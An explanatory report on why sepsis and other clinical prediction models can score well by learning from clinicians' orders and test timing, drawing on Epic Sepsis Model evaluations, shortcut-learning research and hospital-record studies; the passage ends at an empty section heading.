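# Clinical prediction models that rely on clinicians' actions, and why their test scores mislead

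## What clinical prediction models learn from and how they are scored

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as death in hospital or readmission within a month of discharge. Many hospitals run these models inside their record systems, which update the estimate through the day and show an alert on a clinician's screen when it crosses a threshold. These models often predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because clinicians often miss it early and early treatment matters a great deal.

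Suppose a patient on a general ward becomes feverish and confused. At 1:00 p.m. a doctor who suspects an infection orders blood cultures, samples that a laboratory incubates to see whether bacteria grow. The sepsis alert fires at 1:20, and the doctor starts an antibiotic at 1:30. At 5:00 blood results show that the kidneys are failing, so the record now meets the formal criteria for sepsis. Anyone who later scores the model against that 5:00 entry will count the alert as correct and more than three hours early, even though the doctor learned nothing from it. Something like this seems to happen in practice. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the Epic Sepsis Model, a score included in a widely used brand of record software, did about as well as a coin toss when researchers counted only the predictions it made before a blood culture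 order.

### What the record holds

Clinical prediction models learn from electronic health records, the files a hospital keeps on its patients. A record holds vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, laboratory results, orders for tests and scans, drugs, doctors' and nurses' notes, and billing codes. A computer program treats all of these as entries, even though a pulse of 120 is a fact about the patient's body and an order for a chest X-ray reflects a decision somebody made after looking at the patient.

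In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) gave the name "clinician-initiated data" to entries that come from a clinician's specific action, inaction or insight. These include test orders, prescriptions, diagnoses, referrals, consultations and procedures, unless they are routine for that sort of patient. The term excludes direct measurements of the body. The decision to order a non-routine blood test is therefore clinician-initiated, but the result of any blood test reflects physiology. An order for a test that the whole ward has every morning is not clinician-initiated, because it involves no judgment about the particular patient.

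The timing of a test often reveals the clinician's decision. A white blood cell count that a doctor requests in the middle of the night is probably not routine. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues cite an earlier finding that patients with normal counts at such hours had lower three-year survival, on average, than patients with abnormal counts, so the time of the test was a stronger warning sign than its result.

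Even a bill can show a lot of what a clinician was thinking. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues list the first-day charges of one patient with a heart attack, which include two tests for troponin (a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle), aspirin, the blood thinner heparin and a room with heart monitoring, as well as two blood cultures and an antibiotic. The list contains no test results, blood pressures or notes, but a medical student could tell from it that the doctors were treating a heart attack and had not ruled out an infection. Models trained on charges like these, plus basic details of the patient and the admission, came fairly close to the performance of models trained on the full record.

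This report uses the broader term *care-process signal* for any trace in the data of what clinicians or the hospital did, such as an order, its timing, a treatment or the choice of scanner. Deleting the orders from the data does not remove such signals. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that suspicion also prompts people to take more measurements. A worried nurse may check a patient's blood pressure every fifteen minutes, so the number of readings reflects the nurse's worry even though each reading measures the patient's physiology.

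### Training and testing

To build a model, developers give each past patient's record a *label*, the recorded outcome that the model is to predict. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal weights until its estimates fit the labels as closely as possible. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used three labels: death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, and a prolonged stay of about a week or more. Death is about as objective as a label can be. A long stay or a readmission depends partly on what hospital staff decide, so care-process signals can enter through the label as well as through the inputs.

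A flexible model can fit the quirks of the patients it learned from, so developers hold some patients back to test it on. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues divided their admissions at random, using 80% for training, 10% for choosing between versions of the model and 10% for the final test. In this form of *internal validation*, the test patients are new to the model, but they come from the same hospitals in the same years and were treated by doctors with the same habits. *External validation* uses patients from a hospital or period that played no part in development. The systematic review *Reporting and Methods in Clinical Prediction Research* describes it as the most rigorous check of a model's validity.

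Testing a model in a new hospital does not specifically check whether it relies on care-process signals. Doctors in almost every hospital order blood cultures when they suspect sepsis, so a model that relies on the order can pass in the new hospital for the same reason it passed in the old one. Yang and colleagues criticise current practice generally for this problem. Another option is *silent running*, in which the hospital runs the model on live patient data without showing its output to clinicians. This guarantees that the model uses only what was in the record at the time and that its alerts don't change anyone's behaviour. It still doesn't show whether the doctor had already suspected the condition before the model flagged it.

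### The scores

Papers report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) more often than any other measure. It is the probability that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. For example, if two patients with sepsis scored 8 and 5, and three without it scored 6, 3 and 1, the model put five of the six possible pairs in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, call values from 0.6 to 0.7 poor, 0.7 to 0.8 adequate, 0.8 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent.

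When a model updates its estimate during a hospital stay, evaluators have to choose which estimates go into the pairs. The Epic model produces a new estimate every 20 minutes, or 216 in a three-day stay. *Prediction-level scoring* treats each of these as a separate prediction. *Encounter-level scoring* uses a single estimate for each stay, often the highest. If the estimate jumped after the doctor ordered cultures, scoring by the highest estimate uses one from after the jump and gives the model full credit for it.

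AUROC concerns ranking only and involves no threshold. Alerts need one, and once it is in place two other measures matter more to the people on the ward. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the outcome for whom the alert fired. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that turn out to be correct. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, give real counts from 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Texas:

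| | Sepsis at some point in the stay | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 2,253 | 4,930 |
| No alert | 3,180 | 135,522 |

Of 5,433 patients with sepsis, 2,253 had an alert, a sensitivity of about 41%. Of 7,183 alerts, the same 2,253 were correct, a positive predictive value of about 31%. These counts give credit for an alert at any time in the stay, including after the sepsis had begun, and that was the case for half of the 2,253. When Ostermayer and colleagues asked instead how many alerts had sepsis following within six hours, the answer was 550, or one alert in thirteen. The patients and the alerts had not changed, only the rule about time. (They put the sensitivity for that window at 14.7%, but their calculation moves 1,703 patients who had both an alert and sepsis, outside the window, into the column without sepsis. Against all 5,433 it is 10%.)

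Positive predictive value also depends heavily on how common the condition is. Sepsis occurred in 3.7% of those visits. On a ward where one patient in five had it, an alert with the sensitivity and false alarm rate in the table would be right about three times in four. A model can therefore have a much higher positive predictive value among patients already suspected of having the condition, even if it is no better at distinguishing those who have it from those who don't.

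*Calibration* is how closely the estimated risks match the actual rate of the outcome. If a model gives 200 patients a risk of 10%, about 20 of them should have the outcome. If 40 do, the model understates the risk by half, and a doctor who relies on the figure will worry too little. The AUROC would not reveal this, because halving every patient's score doesn't change the ranking. Partly for this reason, the reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* calls for reporting both calibration and ranking ability.

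### Shortcuts

All of these measures compare the model's output with the label, regardless of how the model produced that output. A model can therefore score well by relying on a *shortcut*, which is a feature that predicts the label in the test data but not under the conditions in which people intend to use the model.

When a model makes an ordinary error, such as giving a low score to a patient who goes on to have sepsis, its sensitivity falls and the developers can see that something is wrong. A shortcut is harder to detect. Training favors any pattern that lowers the average error, so a model can learn to rely on blood culture orders, which do accompany sepsis in past records. This improves its test score as well, because the test draws on the same sort of records. The failure shows up only later, when the model is used on patients for whom nobody has ordered anything yet.

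Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe how a model that learns from test orders, and not from their results, could mislead a doctor. The doctor suspects a condition with a poor outlook and orders a test for it. The result is normal and the doctor drops the idea, but the model still rates the patient as high risk because the test was ordered. The doctor may then look for a danger, even though the high rating reflects only the doctor's own earlier suspicion.

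Shortcuts are easy to confuse with *temporal leakage*, the use of information that did not yet exist, or was not yet visible, at the time of the prediction. Yang and colleagues list discharge codes, notes written later and results the laboratory had not yet reported. Developers can deal with leakage by freezing each record as it stood at the moment of prediction. The culture order at 1:00 stays in the frozen record because it was already visible at 1:20. A model may use the order legitimately and still be of no use to a doctor who has not yet thought of sepsis.

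### Sepsis and its label

Most of the evidence on this problem concerns sepsis. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines sepsis as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated response to infection, meaning that the body's response injures its own tissues and organs. There is no gold-standard test for sepsis. Clinicians and researchers measure the organ dysfunction with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. A rise of two or more points because of an infection counts as sepsis and is associated with a roughly 10% risk of dying in hospital. To identify infections in a database, Seymour and colleagues looked for two actions by clinicians, taking a culture of blood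 or another body fluid and giving an antibiotic. If the antibiotic came first, the culture had to follow within 24 hours; if the culture came first, the antibiotic had to follow within 72 hours. They took the time of the earlier action as the onset of the infection. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* (Ranzani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) updated the organ score, but the 2016 definition of sepsis was still current in mid-2026.

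So the usual computable label for sepsis contains two decisions by clinicians. A patient whose infection nobody suspects, and who therefore gets neither culture nor antibiotic, does not have sepsis as far as the database is concerned. Even the organ score is not pure physiology, since some of its points depend on whether the patient is receiving breathing support or drugs to raise blood pressure. And the suspicion is often just that: of the 148,907 hospital stays that met the culture-and-antibiotic rule in the main dataset of Seymour and colleagues, 5% had confirmed bacteria in the blood. (Plenty of real infections never reach the blood, so this does not make the other 95% false alarms.)

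### Two uses that need different evidence

People may want a sepsis model, like most models of this kind, for two different purposes. One is to *rank patients whom clinicians already suspect* of having sepsis. For example, twenty people in the emergency department have had cultures, and the staff need to know who should go to intensive care. The other is to *find patients whom nobody suspects yet*, as the phrase "early warning" implies.

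Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on how the model is used as much as on the model itself. Care-process signals are acceptable for ranking patients, because the tests and treatments are already in the record and may help to sort them. The culture order itself won't help much, since all twenty patients have one. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues see a good use for such models in planning beds and staff, where administrators need a summary of what the doctors collectively think. When the task is to find unsuspected patients, these signals are absent by definition, and a model that depends on them has little information left to use.

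To test the early-warning claim, researchers need to know when clinicians first suspected the illness, but databases don't record this. Researchers instead use a *recognition proxy*, a time-stamped action that stands in for that moment. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* counts a patient as suspected if staff placed a sepsis-screening order or a blood culture order within 30 minutes of triage, and scores its models separately on the sepsis patients who had neither. Other researchers use the first antibiotic, or the first order for lactate, a blood chemical that doctors often check when they fear sepsis. *Truncation* means scoring the model only on predictions made before the chosen action.

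Every proxy for the moment of recognition is off by some amount. Yang and colleagues say that written notes come closest to that moment, but clinicians write them late and inconsistently. Orders have clear timestamps, but some are for routine screening and don't reflect any suspicion. Treatment usually comes later still, and diagnosis codes can lag by days. A doctor may also have been uneasy for hours before ordering anything, so an alert that comes before the order may still come after the doctor began to suspect a problem.

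The choice of event also determines the *lead time*, the interval between the alert and the event researchers compare it with. For the patient on the ward, the alert at 1:20 came three hours and forty minutes before the record met the criteria for sepsis, but twenty minutes after the doctor ordered the cultures.

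## Theory: how a clinician's suspicion enters the data and raises the score

The doctor suspected infection and ordered blood cultures at 1:00, and the sepsis alert could use the record of that order at 1:20. In a case like this, the infection speeds up the pulse and clouds the patient's thinking. A nurse or doctor notices these signs, along with others that rarely reach the structured part of the record, such as gray skin or a daughter's remark that her father isn't himself. The clinician may then order a test or start a drug, and the hospital's software stores the action with its time. Developers later turn these records into columns of numbers, and the training algorithm gives weight to the columns that are associated with the label.

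Developers can build clinicians' suspicion into a model without meaning to. A model that uses lactate results needs a value even when nobody ordered the test. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning*, quote the developers of one published sepsis model, who filled in −9,999 for missing results because extreme values gave better performance than the alternatives. No patient has a negative lactate, so −9,999 marks the test as not ordered. The model had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97 among emergency patients. Prasad and colleagues accept that this marker may well improve the score, but point out that it cannot help anyone recognize sepsis before clinicians are worried enough to order tests.

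### A model that reads one order

A hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sepsis. Clinicians order a lactate test for 80 of those 100 and for 90 of the other 900. Sepsis is therefore far more common among patients with an order (80 of 170, or 47%) than among those without one (20 of 830, or 2.4%). A model trained on these patients, with only one input, whether a clinician ordered the test, would assign a risk of 47% to the 170 and 2.4% to the 830. It would have no data on the test result, pulse, temperature or anything else about the patient's body.

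The model's AUROC is calculated by comparing each septic patient with each of the others, which makes 90,000 pairs. In 64,800 of them (80 × 810), only the septic patient has an order, so the model ranks the pair correctly. In 1,800 (20 × 90), only the other patient has one, so the ranking is wrong. The remaining 23,400 pairs are ties, which by convention count as half. That gives 76,500 out of 90,000, or 0.85, which most researchers would call good.

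If the same model runs in the morning, before anyone has ordered anything, it gives all 1,000 patients a risk of 2.4%. Every pair is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. Waiting for the orders doesn't help the patients who most need help either, because the septic patients whom the model then rates as low risk are exactly the 20 whom the clinicians missed.

A doctor who sees the low rating may be reassured and put off the test, and the rating stays low as long as nobody orders the test. Prasad and colleagues call this an "awareness deadlock" and argue that a warning system in this state would be worse than no system. They present it as a theoretical risk and do not report a case.

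The score also changes when the model moves to a hospital with other habits, even if the patients there are just as sick:

| Where the model runs | Septic patients with an order | Other patients with an order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital that supplied the training data | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 0.85 |
| The same hospital, before any order | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0.50 |
| A hospital that tests everyone by protocol | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 0.50 |
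| A hospital where clinicians test fewer septic patients | 40 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 0.65 |

The risk estimates are also inaccurate. Where a protocol requires the test for everyone, the model assigns every patient a 47% risk, nearly five times the true rate. Where clinicians test only 40 of the septic patients, the model still assigns a 2.4% risk to each of the 870 patients without an order, although 60 of them (6.9%) have sepsis. The model therefore underestimates risk most in the hospital where clinicians miss the most cases.

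For a yes/no input like this one, the AUROC is one half plus half the gap between the two ordering rates. In the training hospital the rates are 80% and 10%, the gap is 0.7, and the AUROC is 0.5 + 0.35. Yang and colleagues show in the appendix to their preprint (Proposition S1) that such a gap is the product of two smaller ones:

*gap in orders = (b₁ − b₀) × (q₁ − q₀)*

Here *b₁* is how often clinicians suspect sepsis in patients who have it, and *b₀* how often they suspect it in patients who don't. *q₁* is how often they order the test when they suspect sepsis, and *q₀* how often they order it when they don't. If the clinicians in the invented example order a lactate whenever they suspect sepsis and never otherwise, the second bracket is 1 and the first is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A testing protocol sets the second bracket to zero because the order no longer depends on suspicion, so the signal disappears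 even if clinicians suspect sepsis as accurately as before. In the hospital that tests only 40 septic patients, the first bracket falls to 0.3 because clinicians' suspicion has become less accurate.

The result depends on the assumption that the order carries no further information about the disease once we know the clinician's suspicion and the model's other inputs. This assumption would fail if a laboratory machine automatically added a lactate test to abnormal samples. Even when it holds, the order may not help the model. If clinicians suspected sepsis only from temperature and pulse, and the model had both, the order would add no information. The risk of a misleading score is greatest when clinicians know things that the rest of the record doesn't contain.

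Ordering rates differ this way in practice. Among the 1,164 emergency patients whom Prasad and colleagues used to train their own models, staff sent blood for a lactate test within an hour for 71% of those with sepsis and 30% of those without. By the formula above, a score based only on whether they did so would have an AUROC of about 0.7. A model that used only age, sex and vital signs from triage reached 0.78 in the same patients. The comparison is rough because the researchers had added patients with low blood pressure and antibiotic treatment, many of whom looked septic but weren't. The gap in orders would probably be wider in an ordinary emergency department.

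### Why training does not tell an order from a symptom

Training reduces a model's average error on past patients. A common measure of that error is the average squared difference between the estimated risk and the outcome (1 for sepsis, 0 for no sepsis). In the invented hospital, a model that gives everyone a 10% risk has an average error of 0.090. A model that uses whether a lactate test was ordered has an average error of 0.062.

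Suppose the column instead recorded a physical sign, such as fast breathing, and the same 80 septic patients and the same 90 others had it. The numbers in the column would be identical, so the error would again be 0.062 and the finished model would be the same. The calculation does not use any information about where a column came from. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) argue in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* that an algorithm cannot separate patterns of disease from patterns of hospital routine, and that it is unhelpful to accuse it of cheating when it uses both.

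Yang and colleagues state the general version as Proposition S2. Adding a record of clinicians' actions to a model's other inputs lowers the minimum achievable error by an amount that depends only on how much the actions reveal about the outcome, whether that information came from the patient's body or the clinician's judgment. The proposition applies to the best possible model for those inputs, and to error measures whose expected value is lowest when the model gives the true probabilities. It doesn't guarantee that a particular algorithm will find the improvement or that AUROC will rise.

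One consequence is slightly uncomfortable for developers. If a model comes close enough to the best possible error, it must be using the actions, because no model without them could do so well. In the invented hospital, where there is no other input, any model with an error of 0.07 has to be reading the order. Better training makes reliance on the order more certain, so long as the order carries information that the other inputs lack. (A larger model is not automatically a closer one, as Yang and colleagues note.)

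The model does predict sepsis better with the order than without it. But by Proposition S3, under the same assumption as in S1, its output contains no information about the disease beyond the other inputs and what the clinician already thinks. A doctor who remembers ordering 170 lactates learns nothing from a model that flags those 170 patients. A model that lists the patients the day team was worried about could be quite useful, though, to a doctor arriving for the night shift who hasn't met them.

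Lasko and colleagues defend the practice. A radiologist reading a film wants to know who ordered it and why, and a pathologist asks what led to the biopsy. They see no reason why a model shouldn't infer such things from the data if it can. That is a good argument for a model that sorts patients whom clinicians already suspect of having a disease, but it doesn't work for a model meant to find patients nobody suspects yet, because no one has ordered the tests whose reasons the model would infer.

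### Do models prefer the easy signal?

The argument so far depends only on a clinician's order predicting the outcome. Separate research on neural networks (models built from layers of simple units with adjustable connections) suggests that some models may rely on such signals more than their predictive value warrants, because the signals are easy to learn.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but could only guess when the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. A rule based on shape would have worked on both sets of new pictures. A rule that counted white pixels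 would also have worked on the first set, because the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these rules cannot be told apart using a test set drawn in the same way as the training set. Developers of clinical models create such a test set when they randomly split hospital admissions for internal validation.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that researchers have no shared formal definition of a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a feature as spurious if it adds information about the target during training, beyond what the core features hold, but adds none once the model is in use. The lactate order fits this definition. If the model is used before anyone suspects sepsis, the order column has the same value for every patient and adds no information.

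The location of the stars was as good a guide as their shape, so a network gained nothing by using shape instead. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested networks on data where the easy feature was the worse guide. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates the two classes. In one artificial dataset, a single straight cut on one feature gave 95% accuracy, while each of several other features gave 100% but needed a boundary of six pieces. The networks relied entirely on the 95% feature, and scrambling all the others changed nothing. When the researchers deleted the easy feature, the same networks learned the hard ones and reached 100%, which shows that they had been able to learn them all along.

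In a second experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks based their answers on the digit alone, even though one of them got 95.4% right when trained on the photographs alone. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the result, but only for a network with one hidden layer, a particular way of setting its starting weights, and data with one easy feature, one hard feature and otherwise only noise.

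Later results are more mixed. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the digits and photographs and finds networks that do use the photographs. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separated two properties that earlier experiments had tended to mix: how well a feature predicts the label and how easily a model can extract it. Networks with nonlinear units relied more on the easily extracted feature even when it predicted less well, and adding layers strengthened this bias. Linear models were nearly free of it. They include logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and is still common in medicine. A logistic regression will use the lactate order about as much as its predictive value warrants, but in the invented hospital that is still enough to produce every failure in the table.

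How strongly the two features correlate with the label also matters. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a network whose true task was to check whether two inputs agreed or differed, while a third input nearly always matched the answer. They proved that the network learns the third input first, and very fast, and that this hinders learning of the real rule. The full proof requires exceptions to the match to become vanishingly rare. They also have preliminary evidence that when exceptions remain a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the rule but never unlearns the shortcut. In a hospital, the analogous exceptions would be septic patients without an order. Clinicians overlook enough of these patients that the fixed-share case seems the closer match.

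More data can help or hurt. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the complexity of a rule and the errors it leaves, so a complicated rule becomes worthwhile only when there are enough examples. In the experiments, networks judged whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. Each picture also had a color, which was an easy but unreliable guide, and a watermark, which was accurate but took a great deal of memorizing. Marty and colleagues predict that as data accumulates, a network will move from the color to the shape of the digit, and then to watermarks that mean nothing in a new setting. They report that real networks did this. A very large database from many hospitals might therefore stop a model from relying on one crude cue but teach it to recognize the hospital. It would not stop the model from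 relying on a lactate order that reflects something the clinician saw and nobody wrote down, because the order is then part of the most accurate rule available.

None of these experiments used hospital records. Shah and colleagues only suppose that spurious features tend to be simple, and it is only a reasonable guess that a test order is simpler for a network to learn than the early physiology of sepsis. The case against the lactate model doesn't depend on that guess, because an ideal learner with no bias at all would use the order, and a bias toward simple features could only increase the reliance on it.

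### Four problems, and the check that catches one

Yang and colleagues separate four ways in which records can mislead an evaluator. The patient on the ward can illustrate all of them.

*Temporal leakage* would occur if the model's 1:20 estimate used the culture result or diagnosis codes. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* points out that hospitals finalize these codes only after discharge.

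*Judgment in the inputs* is the model's use of the culture order itself.

*Judgment in the label* enters through the culture-and-antibiotic rule for sepsis. Yang and colleagues add the example of surgical complications that clinicians grade on fixed dates, so the recorded time may come days after the first concern. A model can predict such a label very well and still reveal little about the patient's state at the moment of prediction. Proposition S4 states this precisely. Suppose a model correctly gives one group of patients a 30% chance of a recorded complication and another group 70%. If every patient who is already getting worse ends up with the complication and nobody else does, then 30% and 70% of the two groups are getting worse now. But if the complication occurs in 80% of those who are getting worse and 20% of those who aren't, the shares are 17% and 83%. The records would look the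 same in both cases, so even correct predicted risks don't establish who is getting worse. This holds even under the proof's generous assumption that the later event depends on the model's inputs only through the patient's present state.

The antibiotic at 1:30 introduces *treatment that changes the outcome*. If it saves the patient, a model trained to predict death will be trained on this case as if the dangerous infection had been harmless.

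The usual check is to freeze the record at the time of prediction, which catches only temporal leakage. Freezing filters entries by when they became visible, regardless of why they exist, so the culture order stays in. The lactate model also passes this check and keeps its score of 0.85, provided that each prediction comes after the order.

Yang and colleagues give an extreme case in Proposition S5. In their example, half of a group of patients will develop a complication, which doctors later verify independently, and the clinicians' suspicion is always right. At hour 1 the clinicians order a test for exactly those patients. At hour 2 a model that sees only the orders fires an alert for each of them. The complication follows some hours later. The model has a perfect AUROC of 1, and its lead time can be made arbitrarily long by placing the complication later, yet every alert came an hour after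 the clinicians had acted. No input came from the future, and suspicion played no part in defining the label. No real clinician is always right, but the example is enough to show that a high score and a long lead time don't necessarily mean the model recognized the complication early.

The same proposition splits the lead time into two parts, the time from the alert to the recognition proxy and the time from the proxy to the recorded event. For the patient on the ward, the first part is minus 20 minutes, because the alert came after the proxy, and the second is 4 hours. If the laboratory had taken an hour longer to report the kidney result, the alert would have seemed an hour earlier. To avoid this, Yang and colleagues want evaluators to choose a recognition proxy in advance and compare alerts with it.

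Authors define these problems differently. *Label leakage unmasked* counts treatment decisions among the sources of leakage. Lasko and colleagues also call it a leak when a model uses a fever or racing pulse from the hours when sepsis was already obvious to the staff but not yet in the label. A claim that a model is "free of leakage" may therefore mean that it uses neither the culture order nor the culture result, or only that it doesn't use the result.

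### What the mathematics cannot supply

This theory shows that a model can score well by repeating clinicians' suspicions, but not how much real models do so. Yang and colleagues analyzed no patient data, and they warn that the numbers in their appendix are "analytical values, not observed clinical effect sizes".

In one of those numerical examples, two groups of clinicians each order a test for half of their patients. The decision to order or not is right 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second. A model trained on an even mix of the two gives a 75% risk to anyone with an order, which is too low for the first group's patients and too high for the second's. A hospital that monitored only how often its staff ordered the test couldn't tell the two groups apart. Estimating how well the model will perform therefore requires measuring how accurate the local clinicians' suspicions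 are, which hospitals don't routinely record.

Proof that a model relies on an order also doesn't establish that a clinician's suspicion prompted the order. Yang and colleagues construct two hypothetical hospitals with identical data. In one, worried clinicians order the test, and in the other, the patient's condition directly triggers a routine order. The same model performs equally well in both, but only in the first does it rely on clinicians' suspicion. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the data, such as the reason for each order.

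The effect could be almost any size, depending on what clinicians act on. If they act on vital signs that the model also has, their orders add nothing to its score. If they act on signs that only they can see, the orders may account for most of the score. Yang and colleagues cite both the near-chance result for an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model and an updated version that lost only about 0.02 of AUROC when evaluators stopped at a proxy for when clinicians recognized sepsis.

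## Hospital-record studies: how well orders and their timing predict on their own

Researchers have tried to measure how much clinicians' actions contribute to predictions for real patients in two ways. Some give a model only the data that record those actions, such as orders and their timing, and see how well it predicts. Others start with a model that uses the full record, remove those data and see how far its score falls. The two methods can seem to give opposite results, even with records from the same hospital.

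### The timing of a blood test

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals as inpatients, outpatients or emergency patients in the year beginning July 2005. They examined all 272 kinds of laboratory test that gave a numerical result and had been done on at least 1,000 of the patients, excluding HIV tests. The outcome was whether the patient was recorded as alive in July 2009, three years after the treatment year ended.

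They first ignored the test results. For 233 of the 272 tests (86%), patients who had the test differed in their odds of survival from patients who didn't, even after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 211 of these tests, tested patients were more likely to die. Blood gas tests, which doctors often order for people who are struggling to breathe, were among the worst signs. For the other 22, tested patients were more likely to survive. These included cholesterol and prostate tests, because doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered them at routine checkups.

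Agniel and colleagues then compared how well a test's timing and its result predicted survival. For each patient and each kind of test, they picked one test from the year at random, plus the previous test of the same kind if there was one. One model used the results and the laboratory's "high" or "low" flags. Another used the hour, the day of the week and the time between the two tests. Both also used the patient's age, sex and race. The researchers could build these models for 210 kinds of test. For 36 of them, neither timing nor results predicted survival better than age, sex and race alone. Among the other 174, timing was the better predictor for 118 (68%) and the results were better for 56.

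The white blood cell count shows how this can happen. A count outside the normal range can mean infection, leukemia or failing bone marrow, and overall the results behaved as a doctor would expect: 94.3% of patients with a normal count survived, against 86.7% with a low count and 87.9% with a high one. The picture changes when a normal count at an unusual time is set beside an abnormal count at an ordinary time:

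| Normal count at an unusual time | Survival | Abnormal count at an ordinary time | Survival if low | Survival if high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. | 85.4% | 4 p.m. | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Sunday | 87.8% | Wednesday | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, and seldom repeat a count within a day unless they think the patient is sick. Delaying the test until the afternoon would therefore not save a patient.

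Some of this signal has little to do with a particular doctor's worry. Early-morning tests are much more likely than afternoon tests to come from inpatients, and Agniel and colleagues found that this accounted for part, but not all, of the link between the hour of a test and survival. Many wards also draw routine blood before dawn so that the results are ready for the morning round. A 4 a.m. blood count from such a ward shows that the patient is in the hospital, which is a much cruder care-process signal than a doctor's suspicion. Some blood values also rise and fall over the day for biological reasons.

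The advantage of timing also depends on having two tests to compare. When Agniel and colleagues used a single test, the numerical result was the most predictive variable for 106 of 248 kinds of test, and the hour was for 104. When they used two tests, the interval between them was the most predictive single variable for 76 of 210 kinds, ahead of the result (56) and the hour (47).

Lactate, the test in the invented hospital, was one of the 56 tests whose results predicted better than their timing, and so was troponin. This doesn't show that the lactate model is sound, because everyone in the comparison had had the test. The comparison therefore leaves out the decision to order the test, which was the only thing the lactate model used.

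Agniel and colleagues used deliberately simple models, and predicting three-year survival is very different from triggering an alert on a ward. They found a similar pattern for readmission within 30 days, which the timing of a test predicted better than its result for 56 of 70 tests. Among intensive care patients at a third Boston hospital, other researchers found that the hour of a test, the number of measurements and the wait for the first test were each associated with death in the hospital, independently of the results. A model could therefore use this information, but these associations don't show how much a full model would gain from it.

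### Predicting from the hospital bill

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues came closer to the models that hospitals might install. They used billing data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. Their main model had the charges from the first calendar day, together with facts such as the patient's age and insurance, the type of admission and the admitting doctor's specialty. It handled the charges as a sequence of up to 100 events. For comparison they took the best published scores of another group, whose models used the full record of the first 24 hours at two hospitals:

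| Outcome | Share of admissions | AUROC from first-day charges | AUROC from the full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 1.7% | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 12.9% | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 20.7% | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call this a modest shortfall. That seems fair for long stays, where the charges model misranks about 18 pairs in 100 and the full-record model 14. It is less fair for death, where the charges model, which lacks results and vital signs, misranks more than twice as many pairs as the full-record model (about 11 in 100, compared with 5).

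The two sets of models also used data from different patients, and the billing data gave only the date of each charge. For a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m., the billing model had half an hour of care to work with, while the full-record models had 24 hours. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained each of their models in less than a day, whereas the other group used more than 200,000 hours of processor time. More work on the billing models might have narrowed the gap.

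However, the 0.89 also comes partly from facts about the patient, such as age. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues report that simple models using only details of the patient and the admission, without any charges, captured most of the signal. Some charges also strongly indicate the patient's physical state. A doctor decides to put someone on a ventilator, but the charge for it also shows that the patient's lungs were failing or that the patient was under anesthesia.

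Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also trained a model only on heart-attack patients from 2013 to 2017 and tested it on those from 2018. It predicted their outcomes better than the general model did, although the general model was trained on far more admissions. The researchers take this as evidence that the doctor's diagnosis matters a great deal, because the same order can mean different things in different patients. Once the diagnosis is known and has a standard treatment, a departure from that treatment becomes informative.

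This is plausible, but a specialized model could predict better for other reasons. For example, age may affect survival differently after a heart attack than after a hip fracture. The specialized model would also be awkward to use. The researchers identified heart attacks from billing groups, which hospitals assign after discharge. On the first day, a hospital would therefore need the doctor's working diagnosis to know which model to run.

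### Why similar scores can come from different signals

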